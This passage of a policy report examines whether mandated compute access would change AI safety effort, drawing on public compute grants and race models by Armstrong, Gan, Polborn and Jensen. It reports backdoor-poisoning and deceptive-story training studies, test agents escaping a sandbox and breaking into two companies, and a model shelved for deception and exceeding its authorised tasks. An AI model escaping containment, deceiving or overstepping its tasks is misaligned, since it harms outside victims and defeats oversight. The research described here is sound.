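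A few projects train language models from scratch. UK-LLM, which covers Welsh, Cornish and other languages of the British Isles, has used more than half a million GPU hours. Cosine, a London start-up, received 500,000 GPU hours for a coding model (Tarre, 2026, *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*).

The most ambitious British claim concerns Prima Mente, which received a million chip-hours for its work on dementia. The University of Bristol describes its Pleiades 2 as a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 80 trillion tokens. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token, which would require almost 40 million chip-hours at a realistic working speed. Either the model uses only a small part of its parameters at a time, which is a common design, or the figures describe something other than one finished training run. In either case, the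 model's reported size is not evidence that a million chip-hours can produce a frontier model.

### How far the grants are from the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 in 2025 cost half a billion dollars, which would buy about 250 million H100 hours at $2 each. At the same rate, Apertus took about 5 million. India's IT minister announced in April 2025 that Sarvam would get about 4,000 GPUs for six months, or 17.5 million GPU hours if it used them all continuously. The table compares these figures with typical and maximum grants elsewhere.

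| Grant or project | Chip-hours | Share of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Model request in NAIRR's guidance | 50,000 | 1/5,000 |
| Cosine (UK) | 500,000 | 1/500 |
| Prima Mente (UK) | 1 million | 1/250 |
| Most that one project could request in the UK's 2026 open call | 1.4 million | 1/180 |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | about 5 million | 1/50 |
| Sarvam (India) | up to 17.5 million | 1/14 |

The largest of these allocations, India's subsidised chips for Sarvam, was therefore about a fourteenth of one frontier training run from 2025. Britain's largest known free grant was 1/250 of that run. The true gaps are wider, because the Grok 4 figure leaves out earlier experiments and the leading developers have advanced since then. Even a Nobel laureate's grant was small by comparison. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* mentions 5,000 hours for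 David Baker, who shared the 2024 chemistry prize. If each of those hours covered four chips, a 100,000-chip cluster would use up the grant in twelve minutes.

More grants of the same size wouldn't close the gap, because researchers can't combine separate grants into one cluster. Nine hundred grants of 50,000 hours would total 45 million hours, nine times what Apertus took, but they wouldn't let anyone train Apertus.

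### Small budgets or small grants?

These programmes fall short partly because they are small, so a mandate on hyperscalers, which have millions of chips, might do better. But a rough calculation for Isambard-AI, the £225 million machine in Bristol, suggests that how officials divide the capacity accounts for about as much of the gap between Britain's largest grant and the frontier. If officials gave one developer the entire machine for four months, the developer would get about 15.7 million chip-hours. That is 16 times Prima Mente's grant and about a sixteenth of what Grok 4's training used.

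In the United States, the programme's small size explains more. CSET calculated that all the computing time NAIRR had allocated on its initial systems might have trained GPT-3.5 once but not GPT-4. The total was about half of what Apertus later needed, even on CSET's generous assumption that the chips always ran at full speed. Combining every grant would therefore not have produced a frontier developer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that frontier runs are beyond academic budgets and proposes that the United States and its allies pool their money to build extremely large clusters. That would address the budget problem, but someone would still have to decide who used the clusters.

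The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promises "Big bets over small wins" and says the government will not spread capacity thinly. Yet in early 2026 more than 350 projects were running on Isambard-AI, according to Narayan's answer to a parliamentary question, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is an average of fewer than 16 chips per project. The limit on each project's hours has risen, however. One route that closed in January 2026 allowed at most 150,000 hours per project, and the UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July, allowed up to 1.4 million.

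That July call shows how allocation rules designed for science would treat a frontier developer. It offered 8 million hours in total. Applicants score one another's proposals, which provides enough reviewers but means that a company would have to show its training plans to other applicants. If there isn't enough capacity for all the strong proposals, lots can decide between them. Officials can pause a project if the country urgently needs the machine. These rules are reasonable for a university laboratory, but a company that has raised money for a four-month run can't plan it if access may depend on a lottery.

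Subsidy rules add a further obstacle. Under the same call, a small company developing a product may receive at most 45% of its project's eligible costs as compute. To use a grant worth $2 million, the company must find about $2.4 million of its own. At the scale of the start-up's $720 million cluster, it would have to find another $880 million.

According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot has no fixed upper limit on requests, but a committee with a member from every provider matches projects to machines and can give them less than they requested. Projects have to share their results openly. That is a fair condition for free public compute, but a start-up that hoped to recover its costs by selling access to its model might well decline the compute.

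The Swiss and Indian cases show that governments can choose differently. Switzerland put about 5 million hours into a single model, which was probably easier to defend because the recipients were public universities and anyone can use the result. India backed a private company, but the company would serve languages that the leading developers had neglected. A British or American official who gave a whole cluster to one start-up hoping to overtake OpenAI could use neither justification, and would face several hundred rejected applicants.

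A mandated reserve of 100,000 chips would supply 876 million chip-hours a year, more than three times what Grok 4's training took. If the largest recipient got about 2% of that, the same share Prima Mente got of Isambard-AI's annual capacity, it would have about 18 million chip-hours. That is roughly what India promised Sarvam, and would support a respectable national model but not a frontier one. A larger reserve by itself would mostly add projects like those Isambard-AI already runs, with strong universities and science start-ups taking most of the hours.

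Public programmes may also fall further behind. Britain plans to expand its public compute resource twentyfold by 2030, to the equivalent of roughly 109,000 of Isambard-AI's present chips. If it then gave all of that capacity to one developer, the developer could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about three months, but this would be five years after Grok 4. The roadmap announcing the expansion also includes a forecast that frontier demand for compute will grow 10,000 times by the end of the decade.

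### Skills, scrutiny and the share for safety research

Most of these programmes were never mainly intended to produce a frontier developer, and they seem much better suited to training people and letting outsiders study AI. *Sovereign AI* advises India to prefer models adapted to particular services, such as health and agriculture, over pursuing a single frontier model. Students who learn to run a job on a few hundred chips may go on to found a competitor, but they may equally join an established developer such as Anthropic, and none of the programmes has run long enough to show which is more likely.

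Good evidence already supports the case for outside scrutiny. Geodesic Research, working with the UK's AI Security Institute, used Isambard-AI to train language models on stories that showed AI behaving well or badly. Models trained on stories about deceptive, power-seeking AI behaved more like the AI in those stories. Positive stories about AI had a strong effect in the opposite direction, even when they made up just 0.1% of the training data. According to the University of Bristol, OpenAI has since used Geodesic's datasets in its own experiments.

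In a second study on the same machine, the institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. About 250 were enough for every model size they tested, although most researchers had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more. Both experiments required control over the training data, which someone who can only send questions to a finished model doesn't have, but neither needed a frontier-sized cluster.

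It is hard to establish how much capacity goes to such work. Two of the University of Bristol's ten stories are about AI security, but ten showcase projects out of a thousand are no basis for an estimate. The UK Compute Roadmap guarantees the AI Security Institute its own track on the national machines but doesn't give the track's size. None of the other programmes seems to publish a share either. NAIRR lists each project's abstract and allocation online, so someone could work out its share with some effort.

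The published priorities suggest that safety has become a lower priority. NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* for the first round in 2024 put safe, secure and trustworthy AI first, and the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* mentions several projects on the safety and security of language models. By January 2026, interpretability, security and trust shared one of six focus areas with scientific discovery. Isambard-AI's grant terms name AI safety research as a purpose of the machine, but none of the six priority areas in the 2026 open call is about safety. Applicants need only explain how they would manage ethical questions.

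Safety researchers would gain more from a mandate than would-be frontier developers, because their experiments are much smaller. If 1% of that 100,000-chip reserve went to safety researchers, they would have about 8.8 million chip-hours a year, more than Britain offered to all applicants in its open call.

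## Estimating how more competitors change safety effort

The telecom and public-compute records both suggest that a mandate would bring in at most one new frontier developer. Epoch AI's estimates of compute use cover five leading developers, so the practical question is how a sixth would affect the other five's safety effort. Most formal models imply that two competitors would take more risks than a single developer, but the models differ on whether adding more competitors increases risk-taking further.

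### Teams that can win by skimping on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

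A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the spread in ability, μ, is large, differences in ability usually decide the race, but when μ is small, a weak team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions.

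Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now one team considers lowering its safety level by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e), which is se. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ.
- If the team was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, it now runs an extra risk of ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

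In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/μ = 1/n and s = μ/(ne). Safety can't exceed 1, so the equilibrium level is the smaller of 1 and μ/(ne), which matches the published result.

Cutting corners raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. More rivals reduce safety only because they make each team less likely to win, and the extra risk a team takes matters only if it wins. With μ and e both at 1, safety is 0.5 for two teams and 0.2 for five, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two and 80% with five. Adding a third team raises the chance of disaster by 17 percentage points, while adding a sixth lowers safety to 0.17 and raises the chance of disaster by only 3 points, to 83%.

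Adding teams reduces safety only once their number passes a threshold. With μ at 5 and e at 1, five teams all take full precautions, but adding a sixth lowers safety to 0.83. Nobody has measured μ or e for AI companies, so legislators can't use the formula to estimate how many days of testing would be lost if a new developer entered. The formula also gives every team the same chance of being the most capable, which overstates the chances of a start-up that has just leased its first cluster.

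### Why information can raise the danger

If every team can see every capability, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second-placed team, Δ. To win, the second team would have to set its safety at least Δ below the leader's, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, and if s is any higher, the second team would undercut the leader. When e is 1, the leader can sustain a safety level of 0.3 with a lead of 0.3, but only 0.1 with a lead of 0.1.

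With n teams, the average lead is μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as teams join. When μ and e are both 1 and teams can see each other's positions, the chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five, compared with 50% and 80% when teams don't know where anyone stands. Teams without this information choose their precautions for an average race, while a leader that sees a rival close behind drops most of its precautions. Leaders that see they are far ahead take extra care, but not enough to offset the added risk from close races.

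Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability. Weak teams then take more risks and strong teams are careful. This is the only version in which adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. The exception has little practical use, since with e at 0.5, five teams are safer than two only once μ exceeds about 3.8, and by then the risk has fallen to about 5% with either two or five teams.

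*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. In the model, public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead is close to decisive. States that learn about each other may discover that they are far apart in the race, and then they compete less.

Which new entrants affect other teams' safety effort under a compute mandate depends on what teams know about who is ahead. If nobody knows, each extra team makes all the others less careful. But a start-up in sixth place changes nothing if everybody knows, because the leader is watching only the second-placed team. AI developers are somewhere in between, since they can test a rival's model on the day it comes out but know much less about its unreleased models.

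### A laggard with a usable product

The Armstrong model has only one move, so no competitor can fall behind and then try to catch up. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), two rival states gradually learn about a technology and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both. A state that knows more can deploy an equally powerful version more safely.

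Stafford and colleagues found that a close race is the most dangerous kind when enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, because the laggard then takes risks only once it has caught up. But if losing would be very costly and the laggard's technology is good enough to win with, it deploys early. In one of their examples, a laggard that deploys its best technology runs an 11% risk of disaster. Once it has caught up, it can deploy something equally powerful at a risk of 1%, so closing the gap makes both states safer.

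They report that these results also hold with three or more players. With three, a single leader with two laggards is safest when enmity is low or the laggards are weak, and a three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the laggards are capable. They also suspect, but have not fully modelled, that extra competitors would make two closely matched powers less restrained, because each would have less hope of winning by waiting.

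A start-up that has bet $720 million on one lease has a lot to lose by coming second, so the danger depends on how good its model is. A mandate that supplied a few thousand chips would leave it too weak to affect the competition. A mandate that supplied enough for a respectable model, but not enough to catch the leaders, could create a laggard that takes risks. The 50,000 older chips that SpaceX is offering from early 2027 might be about enough to do that. However, this reasoning applies a model of hostile states to a very different setting, since a company that loses can be sold or switch to building applications, and a state can't.

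Experimental evidence gives the laggard argument some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These patterns came from exploratory analyses, which are more prone to chance findings than planned ones. Each race also had only two players, so the experiment can't show the effect of adding a third.

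*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a similar pattern between two firms. In its "pacing profile", the follower always races. The leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. A newcomer that gained on the leader quickly would shorten that pause. If it caught up while both firms were still fairly near the safety threshold, both would pause.

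### Recent models that vary the number of developers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. A fixed pool describes a mandate well during a chip shortage, when the chips for a new firm's cluster have to be taken from other users.

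When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and reports that it still holds with more players.

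In the Bueno de Mesquita model, entry can also help if the entrant is a publicly supported project that puts safety first and makes private firms more cautious. UChicago Harris mentions Switzerland as a country pursuing something similar. But Apertus, the Swiss public model, is far from the frontier and seems unlikely to make a leading developer slow down.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the race between labs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. A lab gains from arriving early, partly because a head start improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but it considers only its own share of the danger its speed adds.

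A lab slows down only if an extra month of delay reduces the danger by more than a threshold, which Gan calls its hurdle. With N labs, the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. In the calibration, the hurdle is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Two labs then use 11% of their compute for capability research, three use 50%, and four or five use 95%, the model's maximum.

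The table compares the chance of catastrophe in that calibration with the Armstrong model's results when μ and e are 1. At those values, the model's results are the same whether teams know only their own capability or everyone's.

| Developers | Armstrong model, no information | Armstrong model, with information | Gan's calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 53% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
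| 4 | 75% | 80% | 81% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 81% |
| 6 | 83% | 86% | not reported |

The similar figures are partly a coincidence. Gan took the 75% for three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it. The values of μ and e used for the other columns are arbitrary. The shape of the results is more informative than the levels, because in every column most of the damage comes from the first few competitors. If a mandate had a one-in-five chance of adding a sixth developer, as in the hypothetical case at the start, the second column would imply an expected increase in risk of less than one percentage point.

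Gan's result needs two qualifications. Safety research stays at 5% of each lab's compute, so the model mainly describes how fast labs go, not how carefully they test. The baseline also divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, each lab may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

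*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists who developed the fixed-pool model, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in a contest for a prize, but the least restricted version determines whether everyone suffers a catastrophe. In this model, two competitors are the worst case, and adding more reduces recklessness.

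Rearranging the condition behind this result gives the pressure on developers to loosen their restrictions as α(N − 1)π/(N(N + π)). Here N is the number of developers, α is how decisive a technical advantage is, and π is how much the keenest developer values winning compared with the harm it would suffer in a catastrophe. (π has a different meaning in Gan's formula.) If π is 1, the pressure falls from 0.133α with five developers to 0.119α with six. A sixth developer would increase the pressure only if π were above 19.

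This assumes, however, that the sixth developer is no keener than the rest. In Polborn's model, everyone ends up matching the most reckless player, because a developer that is more careful than its riskiest rival gives up a chance of winning without making anyone safer. If five developers have a π of 1 and the newcomer has a π of 2, the pressure rises from 0.133α to 0.208α, an increase of more than half. The newcomer's keenness would then matter far more than the number of developers. These figures also describe the safest outcome that developers could sustain, and dropping all restrictions is also an equilibrium for any number of players.

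Polborn and Armstrong et al. disagree because their models differ on whose AI can cause the disaster. Armstrong et al. assume that only the winner's AI can, so a team with many competitors can take risks that will probably never matter. In Polborn's model, a developer that loosens its restrictions bears the danger whether it wins or loses, because any developer's AI can cause the disaster. Recent events fit Polborn's assumption slightly better. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was still testing had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A break-in is far less serious than a catastrophe, but this one shows that an AI can cause harm before its developer has won.

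Other recent work studies when developers release a model. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, argues that each added firm makes early release more attractive, so competition policy and safety have conflicting aims. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe how competition can also give a firm a reason to wait, if its rival's release would show whether the technology is safe. Early release is more likely when being first brings a large advantage and when the two technologies are similar, since a safe result for one then suggests a safe market for both. A start-up that trains a standard kind of model on a standard cluster would probably have technology very similar to its rivals'.

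None of this work explains who would enter. Gan and Polborn compare fields of different sizes, but they fix the number of developers before the race begins. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), which models compute prices, does the same. A forecast of entry therefore has to come from other sources, and a legislator should be wary of any single figure presented as combining that forecast with the effect of more competitors on safety effort.

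### Evidence from banks and garages

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), competition could reduce safety because a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. That is plausible, but there are too few frontier developers to test it statistically. Researchers can measure the effect of competition better in industries with hundreds or thousands of firms, but the problem in those industries is less similar to the one in frontier AI.

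In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) asked why American banks had become riskier. Restrictions on entry had long made bank charters, or licences to operate, valuable. A bank that failed would lose its charter, so its owners had a reason to be careful even though deposit insurance covered much of the loss to customers. As competition grew, charters became less valuable, so banks had less to lose by failing. Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital against losses and paid lower risk premiums on large uninsured deposits.

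A similar mechanism could operate in AI. Developers, like insured banks, would bear only part of the losses from a disaster, and a mandate that reduced the leaders' future profits would give them less to protect. But the banking evidence is disputed. Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) argued in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that competition also lowers loan interest rates, which makes borrowers less likely to take desperate risks and default. The comparison with AI is also weaker for start-ups than for established companies. A start-up has few profits to protect under any policy, so on Keeley's reasoning it would be the least careful developer.

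Vehicle emissions tests are closer to a safety test. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million of them from more than 11,000 facilities in New York State, mostly ordinary garages. Garages with more local competitors passed a larger share of cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. New garages also seem to have used leniency to win business. The law restricted what they could charge, so they had few other ways to compete.

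This is decent evidence that more competitors can corrupt a test, and the finding about new garages is a reason to worry about new developers. But the effect depends on customers who want a lax test because other people bear the harm. Some AI customers are in that position, such as those who want fewer refusals. A company that gives an AI agent access to its own files has reason to want strict testing, since it would be the first to suffer if the agent misbehaved. AI developers can also compete on price and quality, which the garages mostly couldn't. The result therefore applies most to dangers that fall on outsiders, such as help with cyberattacks, and least to faults that customers notice themselves.

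### How close today's developers are

In the models where developers can see each other, the distance between them matters more than their number. Real developers are close together. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. The gap varies by subject, and in October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

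There may be no gap between the leading developers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, although Fable averaged 17 points higher when Epoch AI graded both on tasks from its own work. These comparisons exclude the companies' unreleased models, so the real order could be different.

In the public-information version of the Armstrong model, a newcomer three or six months behind would have little effect on the leader's safety if the top two are already level, because the leader already has a close rival. The newcomer would matter if it overtook one of them, or if it behaved like the frustrated laggard and released something dangerous to catch up. A mandate that brings in new developers would therefore affect safety mostly through the small chance that one of them is very capable or very careless.

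### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training or delay release when its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued, according to Qi. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies later signed a petition that made a similar point, blaming "intense competitive pressure", Axios reported in July.

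This is good evidence that competition affects what a safety-minded developer is willing to promise. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the number of competitors, because Kaplan's reason would apply equally with one determined rival or five. It also doesn't show that safety work fell, since Anthropic could have dropped the commitment without running fewer tests. Companies also have some reason to blame rivals, since that sounds better than saying a pause would cost too much.

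OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra points the other way. The company had planned an October release, but the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Earlier in September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

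A simple race to the bottom would not produce that decision. In the public-information model, two evenly matched developers take no precautions, yet OpenAI gave up a release even though Anthropic and Google were close competitors. Either enmity between these companies is low, or something the model leaves out, such as reputation or fear of liability, keeps them careful.

But OpenAI may have given up little by making this decision. It had released GPT-6 Astra only at the start of September, so it already had a new model to sell, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI could have made the same choice for commercial reasons. Shelving a popular, profitable model whose dangers fell on outsiders would have been stronger evidence. The number of frontier developers also didn't change around the decision,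 so nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have released the model if it had faced one more rival.

An episode from December 2025 might separate the effect of a close rival from the effect of having more competitors. According to Qi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources from planned products to respond. Google was already a competitor, so its position changed rather than the number of competitors. If OpenAI's records showed that it tested its next models for less time than comparable earlier ones, that would suggest that being overtaken reduces safety effort even when nobody new enters the market.

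## Estimating how cheaper compute changes safety effort

A mandate that lowers the price of compute could change safety effort even if no new developer appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic could afford more safety tests, bigger models or both. In a 2023 model of that choice by Jensen and colleagues, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely under some conditions and more likely under others. Which conditions apply depends on quantities that nobody has measured for frontier models.

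### How developers divide their compute

Each developer in the model buys compute at a price r per unit. It uses an amount Xₚ to improve performance and an amount Xₛ to improve safety, with these results:

performance: p = B × Xₚ^β

safety: s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and β and α measure how well each kind scales with compute. With β at 0.5, a developer needs four times as much compute to double its performance. θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as the system gets more capable. With θ at 1, doubling performance halves s unless the developer puts more compute into safety. A high θ therefore means a large safety tax, which is the performance a developer gives up to make its system safe. θ could be negative if customers bought only safe systems, as they might with self-driving cars.

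A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance, so one with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times in three. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are s, which makes the probability s/(1 + s). Odds of 4, for example, mean a probability of 80%. In the main version, any developer can cause the disaster, so two developers at 80% have a 64% chance of both being safe. In a second version, only the winner's system can cause one.

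If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the losers get nothing. If there is a disaster, no one gets the prize and every developer loses an amount d. The developers choose their spending once, all at the same time. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the equilibria, the sets of choices where no developer could do better by changing only its own. They tested their general claims at many parameter values but did not prove them, so exceptions could exist at values they didn't try.

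### When a lower price makes developers safer

Their first claim is that when two identical developers pay the same price for compute, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Below that threshold, a lower price makes a safe outcome more likely.

Doubling both uses of compute shows why. The extra safety compute multiplies s by 2^α. The extra performance compute multiplies p by 2^β, which multiplies s by 2^(−θβ). Together they multiply s by 2^(α − θβ), so safety improves only if α is greater than θβ.

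Suppose α and β are both 0.5, which puts the threshold at 1. If θ is 0.5, doubling both inputs raises the odds of a safe outcome by about 19% (a factor of 2^0.25). If θ is 1.5, it lowers them by about 16% (a factor of 2^(−0.25)). A developer that started with an 80% chance of being safe, or odds of 4, would end with odds of 4.76 (a chance of about 83%) in the first case and 3.36 (about 77%) in the second.

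This scaling exercise assumes that developers buy exactly twice as much compute and divide it the same way as before. In the full equilibrium, they choose how much to buy and how to divide it, so that another unit of compute is worth its price in either use. The table also shows the equilibrium for two identical developers when the price halves, assuming that either can cause a disaster and that they lose only the prize in a disaster (d = 0).

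| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each developer is safe at the start | 80% | 80% |
| After doubling both uses of compute | 83% | 77% |
| After halving the price, in equilibrium | 82% | 79% |
| Share of compute spent on safety, before and after | 33%, then 31% | 50%, then 54% |

Developers partly offset the effect in both directions by reallocating compute. A developer that has become safer gains less from the next unit of safety compute, so it shifts some to performance, while one that has become more dangerous shifts some from performance to safety. As a result, the share of compute used for safety moves in the opposite direction to safety itself in both columns. A regulator who watched only that share would mistake a helpful price cut for a harmful one, and vice versa.

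Halving the price is a drastic change, and at these values it moves each developer's safety by only one or two percentage points. But the values are invented, and other values give much larger effects. With θ at 3, doubling both inputs would halve the odds and lower a developer's safety from 80% to 67%.

### Lower prices for one developer

A mandate wouldn't change the price of compute equally for everyone. It would matter most to developers that rent it, and even among those, a ban on discounts could lower the price for a start-up while raising it for OpenAI and Anthropic.

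Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can bring the chance of a safe outcome arbitrarily close to 100%, provided a disaster does some harm of its own (d above 0). The subsidised developer gets so far ahead that it no longer needs much effort to win and can put its cheap compute into safety. Its rival has almost no chance of winning but would still be harmed by a disaster, so it has little reason to build a dangerous system.

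A small subsidy can instead lower safety. When Jensen and colleagues held one developer's price fixed and lowered the other's, safety fell at first unless θ was low. It recovered only once the subsidy was big enough to discourage the competitor. So if a modest discount does harm, a legislator can't conclude that a bigger one would do more harm.

When no government can afford to make compute almost free, the effect of a subsidy depends on which developer gets it. In one set of cases, one developer is twice as good as the other at turning compute into performance, and a subsidy halves the price for whoever receives it. If θ is fairly high, subsidising the stronger developer is best, because a larger lead reduces the pressure on it to cut corners. Helping the weaker one catch up leaves both under that pressure. If θ is higher still, subsidising neither is safest.

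The advice changes if θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster. Both are then fairly willing to spend on safety, but subsidising the leader leaves the laggard so far behind that it cuts safety spending to stay in the race, so helping the laggard is better. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the leader is better whenever θ is above −1, which covers nearly every plausible case.

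In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, people took more risks when they were behind, which fits the argument for helping laggards. But participants chose between a safe and an unsafe option that stayed the same throughout. The technology didn't become harder to control as it improved, so the experiment didn't test what happens when θ is high. A high θ seems more likely for frontier AI, since an agent that can break into other companies' systems needs precautions that a simple chatbot doesn't.

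Giving the discount to whichever developer cares most about safety works less reliably than one would expect. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a developer who thinks safety is hard is better when the other thinks it is trivially easy, but can be worse when their beliefs are closer.

It can also be worse when the two developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. The careful developer takes few risks whatever happens, while the reckless one takes more when it is at a disadvantage. Under many parameter values, it is therefore better to subsidise the reckless developer. Legislatures are unlikely to vote for that, and a developer that expected such a subsidy would have a reason to look reckless.

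A nondiscrimination duty forbids the large subsidy to one company that produces the safest outcome in this model. A cloud company that leased chips to Anthropic for almost nothing while charging OpenAI full price would break section 102 of the Vanderbilt bill, unless it could show that the two were not similarly situated. The duty would also prevent moderate subsidies to one company, which can make the outcome less safe. With one price for everyone, the effect of cheaper compute on safety depends on whether θ is above or below α/β.

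Mandated access could also narrow the gap between leaders and followers. Equal prices would have removed the advantage that SpaceX's biggest tenants had over its small ones in 2026. By the model's logic, removing that advantage makes the field more dangerous if θ is fairly high and less dangerous if θ is low. A government could still openly favour one developer through a capacity reservation, but the public compute programmes suggest that few would.

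### Shortages, entrants and dominant firms

The model assumes that developers can buy as much compute as they like at the going price, which was far from true in 2026. If each developer has a fixed number of chips, a lower price reduces its bill but gives it no reason to divide the chips differently between safety and other work, so its safety effort stays the same. A price rule introduced during a shortage would therefore have little effect on safety effort through this route unless it also changed who got the chips.

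The developer would still save money, which it could spend on things the model leaves out, such as more safety researchers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training its AI models. A 40% cut in the price of that training would have freed about $1.6 billion. A plain access duty would not require Anthropic to spend the money on safety, or even on AI research.

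Jensen and colleagues also assume a fixed number of developers, so none can enter when compute gets cheaper and none can drop out. They note that this makes the model a poor guide to extreme cases, where a developer might prefer to produce nothing. The assumption also seriously limits the model's use for judging a mandate, since supporters want lower prices precisely because they might bring in new developers.

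In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work alongside its capability work. Above a critical number of firms, the effect reverses. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

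An access mandate provides the support but also encourages more competitors to enter, so it achieves only half of Dziuda's combination. Nobody knows whether today's five leading developers are above or below the critical number. The models also differ on what determines the effect of cheaper compute on safety effort, which is how hard capable systems are to make safe in Jensen and colleagues' model and how crowded the race is in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

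Jensen and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the case for one enormous subsidy. They assume the prize for winning is fixed, so a developer with an unbeatable lead has no reason to keep improving its system. Real developers earn more from better systems even when nobody is close behind, so a dominant firm might slow down less than the model implies, or not at all.

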